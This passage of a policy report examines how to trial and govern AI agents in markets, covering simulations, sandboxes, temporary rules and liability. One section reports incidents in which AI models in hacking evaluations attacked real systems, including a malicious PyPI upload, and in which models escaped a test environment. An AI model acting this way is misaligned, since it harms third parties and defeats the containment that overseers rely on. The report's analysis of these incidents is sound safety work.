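What a trial reveals also depends on which users get the agent. If the developer gives it to a random 1% of users, an agent that would eventually have 24 partners has only 0.24 on average, and each error causes about 0.01 further errors. If the developer instead gives it to everyone on one small marketplace, the agents have most of their eventual partners from the start. The trial can then reveal that errors spread, while the damage stays mostly within that marketplace, provided its agents rarely trade elsewhere.

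Some dangers depend on the agents' combined actions rather than on how many partners each agent has. For example, the thousand agents that could each sell $10,000 of a stock could together sell $10 million, when buyers would take only $2 million. In a trial, 100 of them could sell at most $1 million, so the price would hold every time.

### Simulated markets

A simulation can include as many agents as its designers can run, without risking anyone's savings. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is building one with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models will act as portfolio managers, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of simpler programs that follow fixed rules. The researchers plan to examine what makes the models' decisions more or less alike, whether stress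 amplifies the models' effects, and whether interventions change how the models behave. The project was still under way in June 2026.

How much such a simulation reveals about real markets depends on how realistic its traders are. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a classic experiment in which people tend to create price bubbles. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 rounds, a share pays either 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back each share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout, because it pays 0.7 a round on average, the same as the interest on 14 units of cash.

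In 19 markets with human traders, the average price was typically about 21 away from the correct price of 14. In markets of 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the typical gap was about 0.7. For GPT-3.5, the least accurate of the six models, it was about 5.

Henning and colleagues classed three of the six models as closest to the human pattern, because prices in their markets rose well above 14, though far less than in markets with human traders. Prices with Gemini 1.5 Pro started well below 14 and then rose. When the researchers put all six models in the same market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs, but a bubble formed in the third.

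del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, found a closer resemblance. In their experiment, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price for 50 rounds, and the average forecast largely determined the price. In one version, high forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to go up. If the average forecast is 70, the price comes out at about 69.5, although the stable price is 60, so the forecasters barely notice their mistake. In the other version, high forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a good price plant too much. A forecast of 70 then produces a price of about 50.5, and the mistake is obvious.

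Like people, the models approached 60 slowly in the first version and quickly in the second. But this happened only with certain settings for the models' memory and randomness, and even then the copies differed from each other less than people do. Without the human results, a researcher wouldn't know which settings to choose.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's models. Researchers still have good reason to be wary of using language models in place of human investors, because the bubbles under study might not appear in the simulation. This is less of a problem for Project Logos, because the central banks want to learn about the language models themselves. But a real market would also include people, as well as models that nobody has built yet.

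### Agent economies with a border

Another option is to let agents do real business in a separate economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside and outside it can affect each other. They expect that, without intervention, agents will accidentally form a vast and highly permeable economy. If it were fully permeable, the agents would be taking part in the existing economy.

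To make a sandbox less permeable, designers could give the agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. In their later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues add that agents should get outside data only through approved gateways. A person should check the agents' payments, messages and code before these affect real systems.

However, people want agents to do things in the real world, so a useful sandbox has to let some of their actions take effect outside it. Tomašev and colleagues write that a fully impermeable one "would be useless". In one of their examples, two people's assistants both want the same holiday accommodation on the same dates. One assistant gives way, and the other compensates it in the agents' currency. That payment can stay inside the sandbox, but the booking is for a real room. If a fault made the agents cancel bookings all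 night, travellers would arrive to find they had no room, even if nobody had exchanged any of the agents' currency for dollars.

Losses can also spread outside the sandbox through people's wealth. Suppose owners hold $500 million in the agents' currency and can exchange only $1 million of it a day. If the currency collapses, the limit keeps most of the money from leaving, but the owners can still lose up to $500 million. Those who borrowed against the currency may have to sell shares or houses.

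A tighter border around the sandbox makes the agents slower and less useful, so companies will be tempted to skip the checks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how permeable the economy is, so companies and governments would have to act together to make it less so. A tight border also makes the sandbox less informative as a trial, because the agents inside meet fewer of the customers, fraudsters and surprises they would meet outside.

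### Tests that reached real systems

A sandbox can also be left open by mistake. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. In several of these tests, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install software written in Python, and that 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

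These incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, whose belief that they were in a simulation had arguably been reasonable. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew this judgement. Mythos 5 had dismissed considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the test with clearer evidence, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, it took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

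Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave signs of being both simulated and real and could not be solved within its intended limits. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, because the purpose was to measure what they could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents.

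Even a correctly configured test environment may not contain a model. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers therefore need to secure and monitor a test environment as carefully as a live system, even if everything inside it is fictional.

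### Legal sandboxes and what evaluations measured

The FCA opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) explains that a firm can get a restricted licence, a waiver from certain rules, guidance, or a letter promising no enforcement action. The FCA limits the volume of business during the test and requires an exit plan, so that the firm can stop at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. It can also add safeguards for particular risks. For instance, firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money was lost.

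Of the first 146 applicants, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 went on to test. In the first group, 75% of the accepted firms completed their tests. About 90% of those continued towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment. One firm used its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product. The FCA saw these results as early signs of success but thought the scheme was still too small to support firm conclusions about competition.

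*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that there were 73 such sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. It compares firms in the UK sandbox with similar firms outside it. The sandbox firms did better, but no better after they entered than before, which suggests that the FCA had mostly picked stronger firms. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), however, reports that firms raised 15% more capital after they entered and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Hellmann and colleagues compared fundraising in only 38 pairs of firms, so they could easily have missed an effect of 15%.

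They also found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in the same industry and existing ones raised more money. Competitors may have learned from the first firm what the regulator would accept. But the FCA may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

These are all measures of commercial success. They would be useful to a government that wants more start-ups, but they don't show whether the sandbox caught dangerous products or made customers safer. The sandbox also limits volume to protect customers, so a test is unlikely to reveal what happens when many firms' products interact.

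The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox for AI, alone or jointly with others. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the deadline for having these operational by a year, to 2 August 2027. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, and the developer can then train and test the system for a limited time, including under real-world conditions, before putting it on the market. The EU's AI Office may also set up its own sandbox, with priority access for smaller companies.

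In the UK, the second group of firms in the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme includes some that are testing payments by AI agents, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. The group began testing in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027. If the FCA also traces how often one firm's agent passes an error to another's, it will learn something about how agents interact that its earlier figures on launches and investment couldn't show.

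## Can rules be written so that they are revised in time?

A trial is of little use unless officials change the rules in response to its results. Most laws don't require any later review, so they tend to stay unchanged until a disaster. Some legal scholars want lawmakers to plan for revision from the start. US securities regulators have tried this for decades, and in 2026 South Korea and the EU both revised new rules within months.

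### Shared goals and local methods

Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School and Jonathan Zeitlin of the University of Amsterdam describe a cycle they call experimentalist governance. A central authority and local bodies, such as national agencies or companies, provisionally agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress. The local bodies then pursue the goals in their own ways. In return for this freedom, they regularly report their results and take part in peer reviews, where others who tried different methods can question them. The participants then revise the goals, measures and procedures, and the cycle starts again.

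The EU's water law of 2000 set the goal of bringing rivers and lakes into good condition by 2015. Each country writes a plan for every river basin and updates it every six years, and national experts compare their methods. In 2018 the European Environment Agency reported that only about 40% of surface waters had reached good ecological condition. The reporting showed that most countries were missing the goal, but it could not force them to clean their rivers.

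Sabel and Zeitlin expect the method to suit situations where nobody knows the best solution and nobody can impose one on the others. Both conditions hold for AI agents with many owners. To get participants to cooperate, the authority can set a penalty default, a fallback rule they would all dislike. For example, it could limit every agent to ten purchases a day until the marketplaces agree on a way to trace agents to their owners.

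### Laws with an end date

Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), studies two kinds of temporary law. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Experimental legislation applies only to some people, places or firms, so that officials can compare them with the rest before deciding whether to extend the law to everyone. A legal sandbox is similar, though it usually exempts individual firms from rules.

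Lawmakers can amend an ordinary law at any time, but if they do nothing, it stays in force. People who want to change it have to get the change onto the legislative agenda and win enough votes. Under a sunset clause, the law ends if lawmakers do nothing, so its supporters have to make the case for keeping it.

### The long pilot of the US market-wide halt

US regulators first approved market-wide trading halts in 1988, as a pilot. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points, which equalled 12% and 19%. By July 1996 share prices had risen so much that the same triggers equalled only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised them in early 1997, and the SEC said it would work with the markets on a way to review them at least once a year.

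After the first halt, in October 1997, the exchanges switched to percentages, with the first trigger at 10%. Percentages need revising less often because the fall they require scales with share prices. But the market fell only 9% in the Flash Crash of 2010, so there was no market-wide halt. In 2012 the SEC approved the present triggers, which start at 7%, as another pilot.

Nothing set off the new triggers for nearly eight years. The exchanges repeatedly extended the pilot, although it had produced no halts to study. After the four halts of March 2020, the SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to investigate. Their working group included advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Jane Street and three other financial firms. Its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recommended making the rule permanent without changes.

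The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and had not appeared to do harm, but it found the evidence inconclusive on whether they had calmed the market. Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with. Volatility also usually falls during the morning even without a halt.

The working group had also concluded, again on thin evidence, that the 7% and 13% triggers did not create a magnet effect. Since the exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares, the S&P 500 had fallen at least 6% on only five days, and on four of them it went on to fall 7%. That record is consistent with a magnet effect, though it doesn't prove one.

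When the New York Stock Exchange applied to make the rule permanent, the SEC objected that the proposal included no continuing assessment of the design. The exchange then agreed to new duties. Designated trading firms must test their systems every year, and the exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any halt. The exchanges must also review the rule after any market fall of more than 5%, but they have to write a report only if they recommend a change.

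The 5% review is useful because halts are rare. On 4 April 2025, the S&P 500 closed almost 6% down without a halt, so a duty to report only on halts would not have applied.

The SEC approved the permanent rule on 16 March 2022, two days before the pilot expired. The evidence justified keeping a rule that worked and seemed harmless, but the pilot did not show whether halts calm markets.

### A rule tested on randomly chosen shares

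The US Tick Size Pilot was much better designed to answer its question. A tick is the smallest step between prices, normally one cent. Some people argued that wider ticks would encourage market makers to trade small companies' shares by letting them earn more from it, which would help the companies raise money. In 2012 Congress asked the SEC to study the effects of one-cent ticks.

The trial ran from October 2016 to September 2018. The exchanges and FINRA sorted the shares of about 1,200 small companies by company size, price and trading volume, then randomly assigned them to three equal test groups. Traders had to quote all three groups in five-cent steps. In the first group they could still trade at prices in between, while in the second most trades also had to use five-cent steps. The third group had the same limits as the second, plus a rule that favoured venues that had publicly displayed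 the best price. The shares of more than 1,000 other small companies kept one-cent steps for comparison.

Suppose the gap between the best buying and selling prices grows from 3 to 6 cents in a test group with a wider tick, and from 3 to 4 cents in the comparison group because traders across the market are nervous. The wider tick then accounts for about 2 of the 3 extra cents in the test group. Without the comparison group, a researcher might have attributed all 3 to the wider tick.

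In the real trial, the wider tick increased the number of shares on offer at the best prices but also widened the gap between buying and selling prices, so small orders cost more. Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2020) found that among shares with narrow gaps before the trial, the test shares lost roughly 2% to 3% of their value compared with the others. The SEC let the trial end on schedule.

In this case, a temporary rule ended after researchers had good evidence against it. The SEC couldn't have tested market-wide halts this way, but a regulator could randomly assign different delays or limits to marketplaces for AI agents. Assigning them to individual agents within one marketplace would work less well because agents in the comparison group would still trade with agents subject to them.

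### Korea's funds that double a share's daily move

Sixteen funds tied to Samsung Electronics or SK hynix, Korea's two big chipmakers, began trading on 27 May 2026. Fourteen multiplied the daily gains and losses of one company's shares, and the other two rose when the shares fell. Hong Kong had similar funds, and Korea's top financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, wanted to offer investors a domestic alternative with better protection, according to its *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock Leveraged Products* (2026).

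Such funds can amplify price moves. Suppose a fund has 100 billion won of investors' money and holds a position worth 200 billion won in SK hynix. If the share price falls 10%, the fund loses 20 billion won, leaving 80 billion of investors' money and a position worth 180 billion. To bring the position back to twice the investors' money, the fund must sell 20 billion won of shares, and when the price rises, it has to buy.

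Officials completed the advance approval process for single-stock leveraged ETFs in 29 days, compared with an average of 62, to meet a launch date announced by the Commission (Jun, 2026, *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*). Trading in the funds reached 212 trillion won, about $142 billion, in June (Park, 2026, *President orders swift measures on risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs*).

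| Date in 2026 | What the authorities did |
| --- | --- |
| 16 July | Banned new funds of this kind and advertising for existing ones, and announced that buyers would need a deposit of 30 million won instead of 10 million |
| 24 July | Moved the start of the higher deposit from August to 31 July |
| 29 July | Promised to limit the share of a portfolio that investors can put into such funds and to raise trading costs |
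| 19 August | Began requiring new investors to practise with simulated trades on at least five days |

Political pressure probably explains the timing of the measures better than any new finding does. Regulators had evidence of a problem by 5 July, when the Bank of Korea warned that the funds could amplify volatility (Lee, 2026, *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs*), but the first measures came a day after the president publicly demanded action. The promises of 29 July followed an emergency meeting during a market rout, and the finance minister apologised in parliament that day (The Straits Times, 2026, *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout*).

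The size of the deposit is harder to explain. The Commission expected a deposit of 30 million won to shrink a market of about 12 trillion won to between 4 and 5 trillion, but it did not publish the detailed analysis, according to Financial News' *We expected 50 million won* (2026). The Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026) reports that daily trading in the funds fell from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July to 0.7 trillion on 11 August. If the estimate referred to daily trading, as its size suggests, the measures reduced trading far more than the Commission expected.

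The timing of the drop suggests that the deposit caused most of it. It is much less clear whether the measures calmed share prices. Trading halts became rarer after July, but investors' reactions to news about chipmakers may have changed too. In a September report, the Bank of Korea named the surge of investment in leveraged funds as one cause of the earlier volatility (한, 2026, *한은 "레버리지 ETF 투자 급증, 주가 변동성 확대"*). The bank added that leveraged investment from abroad in Korean shares had also increased trading in Korea through hedging. The higher deposit also applies when Korea's own investors buy foreign funds, but Korea couldn't stop foreigners from buying them.

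The revision was fast but came too late for individual investors at ten brokerages, who, according to Jun, had realised losses of 2.32 trillion won on the Korean funds by 14 August.

### The postponed duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, were due to start on 2 August 2026. But the technical standards to help companies comply and the national authorities to supervise them were both late. The European Parliament and Council cited both delays when they amended the law.

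The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the duties would have started automatically. Lawmakers gave the postponement the highest priority because of that deadline, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. The duties for systems built into products such as lifts or toys start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission had proposed these dates as the latest possible start, with the duties applying earlier if the standards were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around but delay the duties even if the standards are ready early.

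The missing standards were good evidence that companies would struggle to comply on time. But since the duties had not started, nobody could have learned from experience whether they prevented harm or were too strict. The heads of more than 40 European companies had also pressed for a two-year pause in July 2025. But the amendment also banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, so it was not purely a concession to industry.

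### What can go wrong with temporary rules

Lawmakers may renew a temporary law out of habit. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly renewed the other two, along with a related power, until March 2020, when it failed to agree on a renewal and all three lapsed. An end date doesn't guarantee a serious review, but these end dates made Congress decide again whether to keep the powers.

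Each renewal also gives industry another chance to weaken the rule. Suppose a rule costs five firms $10 million each a year and saves ten million customers $20 each. Customers save $200 million in total, four times what the rule costs the firms. But each firm has a good reason to hire lobbyists, while few customers will write to a politician over $20. If the rule has an 80% chance of surviving each renewal, it has about a 33% chance of surviving five.

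Industry can also influence a permanent rule, so the risk of capture is not a decisive objection to end dates. Renewals are safer if someone without a stake in the result evaluates the rule and publishes the data. The trading firms that advised on the US halts had useful knowledge, but they were helping to assess a rule that governed their own business, so the SEC's separate judgement of the evidence was valuable.

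Firms also complain that changing rules make it hard to plan. In 2026, for example, Korean authorities brought forward stricter minimum sizes for listed companies, then postponed the next increase by six months when the stock market fell, according to Financial News' *What tune are we supposed to dance to?* (2026). A company near the minimum couldn't know how long it had to grow.

Ranchordás replies that temporary laws can make planning easier, because firms know in advance when a rule might change. A review announced two years ahead is less disruptive than a change made without notice. But two years' notice doesn't help a firm that needs five years to recover an investment, unless lawmakers promise to let the firm continue under the old rule.

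### Lawmaking and model releases

Even a fast revision can be slow compared with AI development.

| Process | Approximate time |
| --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months |
| Amendment to the AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 8 months |
| Tick Size Pilot, from the SEC's order to the end of the trial | 51 months |
| Korean funds, from first trading to the higher deposit | 2 months |
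| Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview | 4½ months |
| Anthropic models, from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5 | 2 months |

A company that releases a major model every three months will release about 13 in the 39 months lawmakers spend on a new law, and two or three during even a fast amendment.

Not every new model requires a new rule. A $1,000 spending limit works the same way whichever model runs the agent. Lawmakers can also put the general goal in a law and let a regulator adjust the numbers, as Korean regulators did with the deposit. This is faster than passing another law, but it gives elected politicians less control over the details.

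Two months was still too slow to prevent large losses in Korea, and harm from AI agents could spread much faster. Revision works best when a halt or a cap contains the damage while officials decide what to change.

### A provisional rule for AI agents

If shopping agents might all switch energy companies at once, a regulator could require marketplaces to spread the agents' requests randomly over a day. To check whether the rule works, the regulator would need to measure an outcome, such as the largest share of customers who switch in any one hour. Counting only collapsed energy companies would be a mistake, because the regulator might wait years for a single case, as the SEC did for a market-wide halt.

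The regulator could randomly choose half of the marketplaces to use the delay and compare them with the others after six months. An earlier review could follow if more than, say, 5% of a company's customers switched within an hour, like the US exchanges' review after a 5% fall. After the trial, each marketplace could propose its own method if it kept reporting the same measure. This process would be close to Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle.

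The regulator would need the marketplaces' records of requests and completed switches, including those of the comparison group, and a way to link agents to their owners. It should agree on this access before the trial starts, because a company whose records look bad could otherwise refuse to share them. Outside researchers could check the regulator's conclusions against the records, with customers' names removed.

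The rule must also state what happens if the review date passes without a decision. A day's delay in switching is a small, reversible inconvenience, so the rule could simply end. A ban on agents publishing medical records should stay in force, because nobody could undo the harm if the ban lapsed by accident. Where both sides are tempted to stall, the authority could use a penalty default, such as a temporary cap on the number of switches, until the marketplaces hand over their data and the regulator decides.

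## Can liability after harm replace prediction by regulators?

Even if officials can revise a rule quickly, they still have to decide what it should require. Liability lets companies decide what precautions to take. A company that has to pay for the harm its AI agents cause has a reason to look for likely failures and prevent the ones that are cheap to prevent. The government doesn't need to forecast those failures, but the company still needs at least a rough forecast and enough money to pay for the harm.

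### When the threat of paying is enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when liability does better than safety regulation. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how this varies across companies in general. Under liability, a company chooses its spending on precautions, x, to minimise

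x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, and q is the chance that a court makes the company pay after one. The last term is the smaller of the harm, h, and the company's assets, y, because the company can't pay more than it has. The best level of spending for society would instead minimise x + p(x) × h. The two expressions are the same only if the company always has to pay and has enough assets to cover the full harm.

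Suppose a safety check costs $0.5 million and halves a 2% chance of $100 million in harm. It prevents $1 million of harm on average, so it's worth doing. But a firm with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the check reduces its expected payments by only $0.1 million, and the firm will skip it. If firms always had to pay for the harm they caused, a firm would need more than $50 million in assets before the check saved it money. If victims won only half the time, it would need more than $100 million.

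A regulator could require the check, but might impose it on firms that don't need it. Suppose half the firms could do $100 million of harm and the other half only $20 million, and the regulator can't tell them apart. The check prevents $0.6 million of harm on average, so requiring it of every firm is better than requiring it of none. The table shows the expected cost of precautions plus harm for one firm of each kind.

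| Expected cost in $ million | Firm that could do $100 million of harm | Firm that could do $20 million of harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator requires the check | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Liability, firms can pay in full | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Liability, firms have $10 million each | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Shavell finds that combining regulation and liability is best when firms can pay for much, but not all, of the harm they cause. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. If firms can pay very little, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing to regulation.

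Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the risk that firms don't. This could easily happen with AI agents. An owner may know her own agent well, but a marketplace or a regulator is more likely to know that 50,000 other agents run on the same model.

Victims often don't sue even when suing would do a lot of good. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a harm of 100 that would cost the victim 200 to take to court. The injurer could cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1% by spending 1, but has no reason to, because the victim won't sue. An agent that overcharges a million shoppers by $3 each would cause this kind of harm, although the shoppers might be able to sue as a group. Lawsuits are also expensive, with several estimates Shavell cites putting legal and related costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But these costs arise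 only if harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to inspect everyone.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that liability should be the main control on the ordinary accidents that courts already handle, while serious hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules. An agent booking the wrong flight is an ordinary accident, but a market crash jointly caused by thousands of agents is more like pollution because it has many sources and many victims.

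### Harm that nobody foresaw

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, so the judge has to decide how much testing or monitoring would have been enough, which is hard for a new kind of system. In a strict liability case, the judge only has to establish the harm and who caused it.

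Negligence also does little to limit how much a company uses its agents. Suppose a company earns $5 each time an agent completes a task, spends $2 on the precautions a court would expect, and still causes $4 of harm on average. Each task leaves society $1 worse off. The company would bear that loss under strict liability and stop. Under negligence, it owes nothing because it took the expected precautions, so it makes $3 per task and will want to run as many as it can.

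Negligence normally covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, discusses a famous 1928 American case in which a railway employee's carelessness made a parcel of fireworks fall and explode. In the panic, some scales fell on a passenger further along the platform. The employees didn't know what was in the parcel, so the court held that the railway wasn't liable. Most economists who have written about the case agree, because the threat of paying can't make people guard against something they don't think can happen.

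If neither the regulator nor the company can imagine a particular failure, making the company pay for it won't lead to a precaution against it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that liability can replace prediction, but liability may still do some good. People who hand a loaded gun to a child can't list everything that might go wrong, but they know that a lot might. A company about to release 100,000 agents that can spend money is in a similar position, and strict liability gives it a reason to release fewer or to start with smaller budgets. It also gives the company a reason to investigate, and Ben-Shahar accordingly suggests excusing a company only from liability for risks that would have been too expensive to discover.

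Courts don't usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable. They also don't usually reduce damages because an injury was worse than expected. A person who negligently injures someone with an unusually thin skull pays for the whole injury. The economic reason for making defendants pay in full is that very large harms can make up most of the average cost. Suppose nine agent failures in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $91 million because it happens when a market is already fragile. The average cost is $10 million per failure. If courts capped payments at $10 million because nobody could have expected more, the company would pay an average of only $1.9 million.

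Courts have mostly kept strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting with explosives. Shavell (2024), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would keep the danger requirement but drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because that requirement exempts common activities however dangerous they are. If courts apply the same test to AI agents, strict liability will become harder to establish as agents become more common.

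### Who caused the 2010 crash?

Whichever liability rule applies, a court has to decide who caused the harm. People have argued for years about what caused the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, even though the records are far better than those most victims of AI agents will have.

The regulators' account began with the mutual fund company that sold 75,000 futures contracts on the CME. The CME called the orders legitimate and pointed out that they made up less than 9% of trading while the selling program ran. More than half of the sales took place after the price had begun to recover. The regulators did not accuse the company of breaking any rule.

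High-frequency traders were also under suspicion. An early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse by reselling so quickly. Their programs did the same on ordinary days, so it would be hard to call the traders negligent.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities announced charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London. Sarao was a spoofer, meaning he placed orders he intended to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. On the day of the crash, his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they would rarely trade. The authorities said these orders made up more than a fifth of all sell orders in the book. But he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., some five minutes before the lowest point,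 and he had used it on many other days without a crash.

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, neither of which required proof that he had caused the crash. The economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor Joseph Grundfest and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin later examined the order book and thought it very unlikely that he had. They considered the large sale and the state of the market that day more important. Even if a court had held him responsible for the whole crash, investors would have recovered little, because he had lost most of his profits in bad investments.

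All of these accounts could be partly right. Lawyers usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. The crash may have needed both the large sale and the fast reselling, in which case each side caused the whole crash by that test.

### Dividing the bill

Ben-Shahar illustrates the problem with two people who light fires independently. The first fire alone has a 10% chance of destroying a field and the second alone has a 20% chance, but together they have a 50% chance. If the field is worth $1 million, the expected harm is $500,000. One way to divide this harm, the Shapley value, averages the risk each fire adds when it is counted before the other and when it is counted after. The first fire adds 10 or 30 percentage points and the second adds 20 or 40, so their averages are 20 and 30. The first person therefore pays 40% of the expected harm, or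 $200,000, and the second pays 60%, or $300,000.

These shares add up to the whole harm, but they don't deter enough. If the first fire is already burning, the second adds $400,000 of expected harm, but its owner expects to pay only $300,000, so someone who gains $350,000 by lighting it will go ahead. Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed in 1991 that each person should pay for all the harm they add to the harm the others cause. The owners would then pay $300,000 and $400,000 on average. Together, they would pay $200,000 more than the harm, and the surplus could go to the state as a fine.

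With many agents, this method can fail completely. In the example of the 1,000 agents, each sells $10,000 of a stock when buyers will take only $2 million. If any one of them had not sold, the others would still have sold $9.99 million and the price would still have collapsed. By this method, each agent added nothing to the harm, so its owner would pay nothing. Courts make exceptions to the but-for test, for instance when either of two fires alone would have burned down a house, but it's less clear that they would make one for an agent responsible for a thousandth of the sales.

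A court could instead divide the damages in proportion to sales. California's Supreme Court did something similar in 1980, when it divided damages by market share among the makers of DES, a drug whose victims often couldn't tell which company's pills had harmed them. If the 1,000 agents did $50 million of harm, each owner would owe $50,000. That would deter an owner from making a $10,000 sale if she expected a crash, but to expect one she would have to guess what the other 999 agents were about to do.

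When several parties act independently but cause harm together, Shavell finds that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability. Suppose two companies' agents can set each other off, and each company could spend $0.5 million to cut the expected harm by $0.7 million. If strict liability splits the damages equally, each company's precautions save it only $0.35 million, so neither takes them. Under negligence, a company that is careless while the other is careful pays all the damages, so it's cheaper to be careful. But strict liability deals better with surprises, and an accident between AI agents may well be both a surprise and a joint harm, which leaves courts with a dilemma. Negligence also works this well only if a court can tell what each company should have done.

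Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty of tracing accountability in large groups of agents a "problem of many hands". If no single company could have prevented a failure, making each company pay a share could compensate the victims, but it wouldn't prevent another failure unless the companies could agree on a joint remedy.

### Finding someone who can pay

A victim first has to find out whose agent caused the harm. Governments could require owners to register their agents, and marketplaces could turn away unregistered ones. A fraudster still wouldn't register, or would use a stolen name, and a careless owner could register the agent to a company with no money.

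Joint and several liability helps with the second problem. A victim can collect the whole amount from any one of the responsible parties, which must then recover the others' shares. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would authorise this for all the companies in a frontier model's value chain, from the developer to the firms that build on it. The developer would then have a reason to be careful about its customers. But it might end up paying mostly for other companies' mistakes, and might stop serving small firms to avoid that. Joint liability also makes sense only for parties with some control over the risk. As Shavell points out, making a homeowner pay for accidents caused by a truck on its way to her house would lead to more lawsuits but improve safety very little.

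The government could also require companies to post a bond, money set aside in advance to pay for harm. A $50 million bond would make the firm in the first example willing to run the safety check. But that firm has only $10 million, and if nobody will lend it the rest, it will have to close, even if its product does more good than harm. Shavell calls minimum asset requirements "a somewhat blunt instrument" for this reason. The government could instead tax the expected harm before anything happens. The firm could afford a tax of $2 million, reduced to $1 million if it ran the check, although it could never pay for $100 million of harm. But to set the tax, the government would have to predict the chance of an accident, which is 2% in this example.

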